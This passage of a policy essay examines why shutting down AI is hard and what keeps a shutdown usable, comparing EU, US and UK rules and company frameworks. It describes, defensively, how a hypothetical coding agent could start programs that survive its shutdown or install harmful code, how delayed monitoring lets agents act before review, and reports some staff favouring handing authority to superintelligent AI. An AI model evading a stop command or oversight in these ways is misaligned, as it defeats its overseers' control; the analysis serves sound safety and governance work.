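The dilemma disappears if a country expects its own AI to do it enough harm. If continuing did 5 points of harm at home, the country would gain by stopping even if its rival carried on. A country therefore has a strong competitive reason to keep a useful technology, but little competitive reason to keep running a particular system that endangers it. Leaders who are unsure how dangerous their system is may still keep it running, as they would any useful technology.

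### Three trillion dollars of promises

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some items unrelated to AI.

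Much of this money is still unspent, so not all of it is a sunk cost. Suppose a company has leased a data centre for 20 years at $100 million a year, or $2 billion in total, and would owe $600 million if it ended the lease now. It has to pay that $600 million whether it stays or leaves, so that part should not affect its decision. Leaving would save it the other $1.4 billion.

| Money | What it is | How it should affect a shutdown |
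|---|---|---|
| Chips and buildings already paid for | Sunk cost | Only their future use or resale value counts |
| Payments a company owes even if it cancels | Sunk in effect | Not at all |
| Spending a company can still cancel | Avoidable cost | Cancelling saves money |
| Services that customers rely on | Live dependency | The loss of the service counts in full |
| Loans and pensions that rely on AI companies' success | Live dependency | The wider damage from losses counts |

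The landlord in this example would lose the $1.4 billion that the company saved. Much of that is a transfer between businesses, not a loss to society. The loss becomes a wider problem if the landlord has borrowed against the rent and can't repay its bank, and the bank then lends less to everyone else.

In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that AI borrowing was adding to risks of this kind. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's products. A shutdown would then hurt the chipmaker as both a seller and an investor. Because the arrangements are opaque,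 officials may not know in advance who else would lose money.

Financial losses could therefore discourage a shutdown even where few people need the AI for their work. The effect depends heavily on how long the shutdown lasts. A company that turns off a model for three days loses some sales but can still pay its lenders. A permanent ban on advanced AI could make many of these loans impossible to repay. But investors might treat a short pause as a sign of a longer one, so even a pause could make share prices fall sharply.

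People already disagree about whether a government would rescue an AI company in trouble. In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested that a government guarantee could help finance data centres. She soon said that OpenAI was not seeking one. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad business decisions. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout, because the United States had at least five leading AI companies and others would replace any that failed.

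Sacks's reasoning works well for the bankruptcy of one company. It is less convincing if all five are in trouble together, as they would be after a shutdown of advanced AI. A government might then prefer a rescue to a panic, as Switzerland did with Credit Suisse, whatever it had said beforehand. A government that had guaranteed an AI company's debts would also be more reluctant to order the company to stop for safety reasons, because it would then have to pay those debts.

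However, a rescue would not require keeping a dangerous model running. The government could lend to the company, or protect its lenders, while the model stayed off. That would be expensive, but officials could then decide what to do about the model without having to weigh the risk of a financial crisis.

### Should people keep the power to decide?

The argument from dependence assumes that leaders would want to stop a dangerous system. In November 2026, AI leaders disagreed in public about how much authority people should give up. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions who said that some employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view point to driverless cars, saying that it makes sense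 for people to drive much less once the evidence shows that the cars are safer than human drivers.

Mills also collected remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in a February interview that people would want to hand decisions to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

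Leaders at rival companies had been speaking out against such a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". In October, OpenAI's head of strategic futures had criticised a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. He said people held this view because they thought the outcome was inevitable, not because it was good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

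Amodei replied on the day the Axios report appeared. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei opposes letting AI govern society, which he distinguished from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thought it might be right to slow or stop some uses, for example if they threatened severe job losses or let AI build its own successors without enough human supervision.

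Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks (*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026).

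Amodei, Altman and Wang all publicly reject government by AI. But they work for companies that sell increasingly independent AI, and Anthropic had just begun trading on the stock market, so their statements are weak evidence of what they would do if a profitable system had to be shut down.

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is important for democracy, but institutions can still come to depend on AI that only completes tasks. Weizenbaum's welfare computers only processed cases, and they still became a barrier to change. A minister could keep every legal power over a benefits system and still have nobody left who could work out, without AI, what to pay each family.

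## What would keep the shutdown of AI usable, and do the rules require it?

Besides legal power, an organisation needs five things to keep a shutdown usable: a working switch, someone with the authority to use it, a threshold set in advance, a fallback, and practice. All five cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong, so organisations tend to let them lapse unless a rule or a habit keeps them going.

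*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early plan for AI companies, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation. It adapts the methods that computer security teams use against attacks, and puts most of the difficult decisions in a preparation stage before any alarm. O'Brien, Ee and Williams noted that Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, before other businesses had built much on either. They worried that companies would be more reluctant to make later withdrawals.

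### A switch that stops everything it should

A company can often contain a danger without a full shutdown. It can block certain users, limit how many requests they make, remove functions or forbid high-stakes uses. In one scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises its hourly limit on requests, and criminals then use the model for cyberattacks. The company restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers, such as emergency services. In another scenario, attackers could break into the approved accounts too, so the company has to withdraw the model completely.

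Even a full shutdown can leave problems behind. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used methods from aviation and nuclear safety to list ways a stop command could fail at a hypothetical AI company. The company's coding agent, a program that writes and runs code by itself, works on the company's own software. The agent might have started other programs that keep running after engineers stop it. Automated systems might already have installed its harmful code. An abrupt stop could also come after the agent had deleted old files but before it had written the new ones.

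Engineers therefore need a record of everything the agent has started, and a way to cut its network access and cancel its passwords if the normal shutdown command fails. Keeping that record and testing the cut-off takes engineering time that the company could have used to build products.

Carlucci and colleagues also propose that a company should not deploy AI in a way that creates technical or operational dependencies that prevent a safe rollback or emergency shutdown. If such a dependency appears later, the company should restore its ability to stop the AI before the AI continues any work that affects safety. A company can follow the first part of this rule by refusing to launch a system it could not stop, but the second part is much harder to follow. If a hospital cannot safely run its emergency department without an AI system, it also cannot safely suspend the system while it builds a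 fallback. It would have to keep the AI running and restore its ability to stop it as fast as it could.

Because no company can switch off open-weight copies on other people's computers, some researchers want governments to prepare a broader way to shut AI down. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) examined what an internationally coordinated halt would need. They rated tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and restricting chips at the data centre as ready to use, meaning that no technical obstacle remains. Chips that report their own location or enforce limits on their own use still lack working prototypes. The three work at MIRI, which favours a halt, but their point that governments have to build this equipment before they need it does not depend on that view.

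Controls on running models, as opposed to training them, are further along, but a determined government could easily defeat them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 such controls and found that 15 already had a commercial version of the underlying technology. None was adequate against a capable state running the model itself.

Barnett and Scher (2025) wrote in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that it should be uncontroversial for humanity to be able to stop AI development if it decides to. But who holds that ability is controversial. Governments already cut off the internet to hinder protests, and with a switch for AI they could cut that off too.

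The EU's AI Act directly requires an off switch for high-risk AI systems, much as European trading rules do for algorithms. High-risk systems include those used in employment, education, credit decisions, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the rule on human oversight, requires developers to let the people overseeing such a system interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This makes the system technically stoppable, but the rule does not require the bank or power company that uses it to be able to manage without it.

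The requirement is not yet in force because the EU postponed it through an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The date for stand-alone systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. AI built into products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. From those dates, a developer that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, under the European Commission's *Article 20*.

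California nearly adopted a broader requirement in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Before training one of the most expensive models, a developer would have had to build in a way to shut it down fully. The shutdown would have had to cover training, the finished model and modified versions, but only those under the developer's control. The bill would also have required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

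### Someone who may use it

In many dangerous industries, any worker who sees a serious hazard may halt the job without asking a manager, a power called stop-work authority. O'Brien and colleagues point to Toyota's production line, where any operator can pull a cord to pause production. Amazon similarly let its customer support staff withdraw a product after complaints about defects.

Giving more people this authority leads to more false alarms. Suppose 200 employees can each pause a company's AI system for two hours, each pause costs $50,000, and each employee pauses it by mistake once in 20 years. The company will have ten false alarms a year, costing $500,000. If a serious fault would occur once in 50 years and do $100 million of harm, the expected harm is $2 million a year. The arrangement is worthwhile if it prevents more than a quarter of that harm.

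A company can limit the harm from these mistakes by giving some staff the power to order only a short pause. An engineer on night duty might be able to stop a model for two hours, while only a senior manager could extend the stop or restart the model early. The engineer then needs to be confident only that two hours without the model would do less harm than a possible fault.

People will rarely shut a system down if a false alarm could end their career. Carlucci and colleagues list this among the causes of late shutdowns, where someone knows the safe action but would suffer personally for taking it. Others assume that a colleague is already dealing with the problem. An employer can promise in writing not to punish anyone who stops a system honestly and on reasonable grounds, even if nothing turns out to be wrong. The investigators of the 2003 blackout recommended similar protection for grid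 operators who cut power under approved guidelines. The promise should not cover someone who stops a rival team's project out of spite. Employees will believe it only after the employer has kept it following an expensive mistake.

AI companies' published documents are clearer about who can approve the use of a model than about who can stop it. Carlucci and colleagues combined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with other company reports and current laws to describe a typical developer. In their description, a senior safety officer can authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit. The developer can also pause or restrict a model already in use, or replace it with a weaker model or with people, but the description doesn't identify who may order this. The companies may well have assigned this power internally, but outsiders can't check whether the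 person who would give the order also runs the product that would lose money.

Under the EU's rules for high-risk AI, the European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A junior clerk who must monitor a system but may not overrule it would not meet that standard. National authorities can also make a company withdraw or recall a system that presents a risk, under the procedure reproduced in Springlex's *Article 79 Procedure at national level for dealing with AI systems*. The EU's AI Act excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so none of these rules would cover a European defence ministry in the Pentagon's position.

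General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, come under a different part of the Act. *Article 93* allows the European Commission to "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate. A developer that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power has applied since August 2026. The Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the developer first, which suits a slow disagreement about risk better than a fault that is already causing harm.

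American law gives no official a comparable power designed for dangerous AI. The June 2026 directive that led Anthropic to disable two models relied on export controls. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of large AI developers who report serious risks, but it does not protect them if they switch the model off.

### A threshold set before the alarm

O'Brien and colleagues give an example of a threshold for an AI company worried about biological weapons. The company acts if there is clear evidence that someone has used its model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism by the same methods. It calls an emergency meeting, limits the model to approved safety-critical customers, and moves everyone else to the previous model until it has fixed the problem. Because the company has already agreed on what evidence would count and how to respond, the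 meeting can concentrate on whether the evidence is real.

Some triggers should work without a meeting, like the relays that disconnect electricity customers. For example, a filter has to block instructions for making a pathogen before the user sees them. O'Brien and colleagues also want staff to be able to act on unforeseen dangers before the evidence reaches any threshold.

Speed is a particular problem with AI agents. Carlucci and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of its internal monitoring, in which the review comes about 30 minutes after an agent's work. An agent that makes ten changes a minute could make 300 before the review. Slowing it to one change a minute would reduce this to 30, but the company would lose much of the benefit of using it. The company could instead slow only the actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data or changing security settings.

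AI can also fail without stopping or setting off an alarm. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, describes a lender whose AI assesses loan applications. When the lender begins serving a new group of customers, the model keeps answering promptly but becomes less accurate. A monitor that checks only whether the service is running would report no problem. Shelby recommends that the firm decide beforehand how inaccurate a model must become to count as having failed.

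The lender could have staff recheck 200 of the model's decisions each day. If the model normally gets 2% wrong, they should find about four errors. A rule that stops the model at nine or more errors would cause a false alarm on about one day in 50. If the error rate rose to 6%, the rule would catch it on the first day about 85% of the time. A lower limit would catch the fault sooner but cause more false alarms. Such checks work best when people can quickly tell whether a decision was wrong, but with a loan it may take years to find out.

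Thresholds can also weaken gradually. Carlucci and colleagues predict that staff will grow used to warnings that come to nothing, remove monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem, and grant more exceptions. Each change may be reasonable, but together they leave less protection. A new model can have the same effect immediately if the monitors still look for the old model's mistakes. These predictions are based on public documents, not on observation of a company at work. The predictions suggest that a company should review its thresholds whenever it changes models, as well as once a year.

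An expiry date, like the one on the American phone-records program, is a threshold that requires no evidence of harm. A hospital board could approve an AI system for 12 months, after which the hospital must stop using it unless the board votes to continue. The board should hold that vote several months before the approval expires, so that staff have time to switch to an alternative. If the hospital has no fallback by then, the board will almost certainly renew the approval.

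The laws leave most of these thresholds to the companies. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they decide whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk and what they do about it, but not when they would shut down a model already in use. New York's RAISE Act, which closely follows SB 53 and takes effect in January 2027, has the same gap. The vetoed SB 1047 would have filled it by requiring developers to describe in detail the conditions for a full shutdown. Under the EU's high-risk rules, organisations that use a system must suspend it if it presents a risk (Steptoe, *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems*, 2024). But the organisation itself judges whether it has reason to think there is a risk, and a manager who depends on the system may be slow to decide there is one.

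### A fallback with people in it

Shelby argues that a fallback that exists on paper but has no resources is not a control. Firms often name human oversight as their protection against AI failure, but it protects them only if they still employ enough people who can do the work without AI and who do it often enough to stay competent. Shelby sorts AI systems by how important they are and by what could replace them.

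| What could take the AI's place | Shelby's term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Another model or supplier | Substitutable | An office moves its document searches to a rival's model |
| A slower or simpler method | Degradable | Staff in a call centre answer customers themselves |
| Nothing | Irreducible | A bank has discarded the older program that once looked for suspicious payments |

A system can move down this table without anyone changing the AI. A bank with an AI assistant may cut its call centre to save money while its records still list the call centre as the fallback.

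A fallback only has to do the essential part of the AI's work. Suppose a bank's assistant and its call centre together answer 10,000 questions a day, and each employee can answer 50. Without the assistant, answering them all would take 200 people. But if only 2,000 of the questions are urgent, such as reports of stolen cards, 40 people could answer those while other customers wait. Before the shutdown, the bank has to decide which questions are urgent and make sure the 40 people can access accounts without the assistant.

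A second supplier is often cheaper than a staffed fallback, but it protects against fewer kinds of failure. If two suppliers each fail on 1% of days for unrelated reasons, both will fail on the same day about once in 27 years. If a tenth of each supplier's failures come from a cloud company they share, that will happen about once in two and a half years. The second supplier still helps a great deal with outages, but not with a flaw that all the leading models share. Shelby compares this shared dependence to a monoculture, in which one disease can kill the whole crop. A fallback for that case has to work differently from the models, like the bank's older payment program or a team of people.

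O'Brien and colleagues want AI companies to arrange fallbacks with safety-critical customers and to sign contracts that allow the company to withdraw a model. A customer with such a contract knows it must prepare, and the company has less reason to fear a lawsuit if it withdraws the model. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that for some uses, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, it may be safer to limit AI's role from the start than to rely on a fallback.

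Switching an AI system off doesn't bring back what it replaced. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that lost skills, altered routines and mistaken records can outlast a withdrawn system. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials wrongly accused about 26,000 families. In 2021, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. Officials' harsh treatment of the families did much of this damage, so the case doesn't isolate the algorithm's lasting effects, but it shows that a fallback team may need to correct old decisions as well as make new ones. If the team relies on records that the AI filled with errors, it will repeat the AI's mistakes. Frimpong therefore recommends preserving a record of the system's decisions when it stops, reviewing those decisions and making a named person responsible for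 correcting them.

Financial rules come closest to requiring a real fallback. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, and Shelby notes that it covers AI that supports a financial service. When an outside supplier's technology supports a critical or important function, the firm must have a documented plan for leaving that supplier without disrupting its business. The firm can plan to move the work to another supplier or bring it in-house, so a bank could meet the rule by arranging to swap one AI company for another and still be unable to work without AI.

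Britain's rules for financial firms focus on services rather than suppliers. A firm must identify its important services, set the longest disruption that customers and markets could tolerate, and stay within that limit in severe but plausible conditions. The limit determines how quickly the firm's fallback has to work if somebody stops an AI system, but it doesn't set a threshold for stopping one. Shelby suspects that many firms have left AI out of their disruption plans, because the staff who check AI for fairness and accuracy rarely work with the staff who write those plans.

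An early version of Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act would have required operators of critical infrastructure to be able to disable an AI system's control of a facility and return control to people. The version that became law requires a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of recognised standards. An operator could include a staffed fallback in that policy but does not have to. The EU's AI Act mentions backup plans as one way for developers to make a high-risk system robust, but it also does not require the organisations that use the system to keep people who could replace it.

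### Practice before an emergency

Google found an unusual way to stop its engineers from depending too heavily on Chubby, one of its internal services. Chubby helps programs on many computers coordinate, for example by ensuring that only one of them changes a file at a time. It failed so rarely that other teams built services that could not work without it. When Chubby failed, those services failed too, and the public noticed.

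The 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*, by Google engineers, describes the solution. Google sets a target for how reliable Chubby should be. If Chubby has been more reliable than that in a given quarter, engineers switch it off on purpose. With a target of 99.99%, for example, Chubby could be unavailable for about 13 minutes in a 90-day quarter. If it had already failed for three minutes, the engineers could take it down for another ten. Teams that depend on it too heavily find out early, while the mistake is still easy to correct.

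The method would partly suit AI, because a short planned stop shows which programs rely on a model, including those whose owners do not know it. But Google controlled both Chubby and the services that used it, and ten minutes was long enough to expose software that could not handle an outage. An AI company doesn't control its customers' work, and people can wait ten minutes for a chatbot to return. A drill can show whether an office can manage without AI only if it lasts long enough that staff cannot postpone the work.

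An organisation can run this kind of drill without its AI supplier's help. A hospital's managers might choose one department, bring in extra staff and block every AI service there for a day, including rival models and AI features inside other software. Blocking only the main model would test whether the department could change supplier, not whether it could work without AI. The person who would order a real shutdown should give the order, so that the drill also shows how long the decision takes. Afterwards the managers would know which tasks stopped, how much work had piled up and who could still do it by hand. A doctor should be able to end the drill at any moment to protect patients.

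Drills can cost little. Suppose an insurer has 500 claims staff who produce 20% less without AI. Two half-day drills a year would lose 100 person-days of work, or about $40,000 at $400 a day. If practice reduced the cost of a real shutdown from $20 million to $12 million, and the insurer expected one shutdown in 50 years, it would save an average of $160,000 a year. The drills would also give it a much better estimate of C, the cost of stopping, for its next decision.

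Drills by AI companies are riskier, since the company can't see which customers would be in danger. It could give notice, switch off one region at a time and leave hospitals connected. But hospitals would then get the least practice although they may need it most, so they would have to run their own drills under closer supervision. The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 tested Anthropic's ability to switch models off, but hardly tested how its customers would cope, because the models were so new.

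Repeated drills may also lead staff to treat a real order as another exercise, or to arrange their work around the announced date. Carlucci and colleagues warn that an unnecessary shutdown can make people less willing to order or carry out the next one. Managers can reduce these risks by varying the dates and fixing at least one problem that each drill reveals, so that staff see a reason for the disruption.

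DORA requires firms to test their exit plans sufficiently and review them periodically. They must also test their wider continuity plans at least once a year. British financial firms must test whether they can stay within their limits on disruption. A regulator could use either set of rules to ask for a day without AI, but a firm may choose to test a different scenario, such as a cyberattack or the loss of a data centre. The EU's AI Act requires training for the people who oversee high-risk systems, but not a rehearsal of a shutdown.

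### Which rules cover which requirements

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed further rules in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and a government power to block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That wait could keep the model easy to shut down for a while, because evaluators could look for faults before the company's researchers came to rely on it. These measures mainly concern companies that develop AI, so a hospital or benefits office that uses it would still need its own fallback.

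The table sets existing rules and company frameworks against the five requirements. It includes SB 1047 for comparison, although it never became law.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Switch | Authority | Threshold | Fallback | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Stop button or similar | Trained overseers and national authorities | Users must suspend a system that presents a risk | Backup plans optional | Training, but no drill |
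| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Withdrawal or recall on request | European Commission | Decided case by case | Not required | Not required |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Not required | Protects staff who report risks | Developers set their own for dangerous abilities | Not required | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Applies from January 2027 | Not required | No power to order a shutdown | Developers set their own for dangerous abilities | Not required | Not required |
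| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Full shutdown | Senior staff responsible for the safety plan | Conditions for shutdown written in advance | Developers consider disruption | No drill |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | In force | Not required | Not specified | Not specified | Risk management policy | Not required |
| EU's DORA, financial firms | In force | Ability to leave a supplier | The firm's management | Not specific to AI | Exit plan, which may use another AI supplier | Regular tests |
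| British resilience rules, financial firms | In force | Not required | Accountable senior managers | Limit on disruption, not on harm from AI | Service must stay within the limit | Tests of severe scenarios |
| AI companies' own frameworks | Published | Ability to pause or restrict | No holder named for a pause | Levels of dangerous ability | Weaker model or people | Tests of monitoring |
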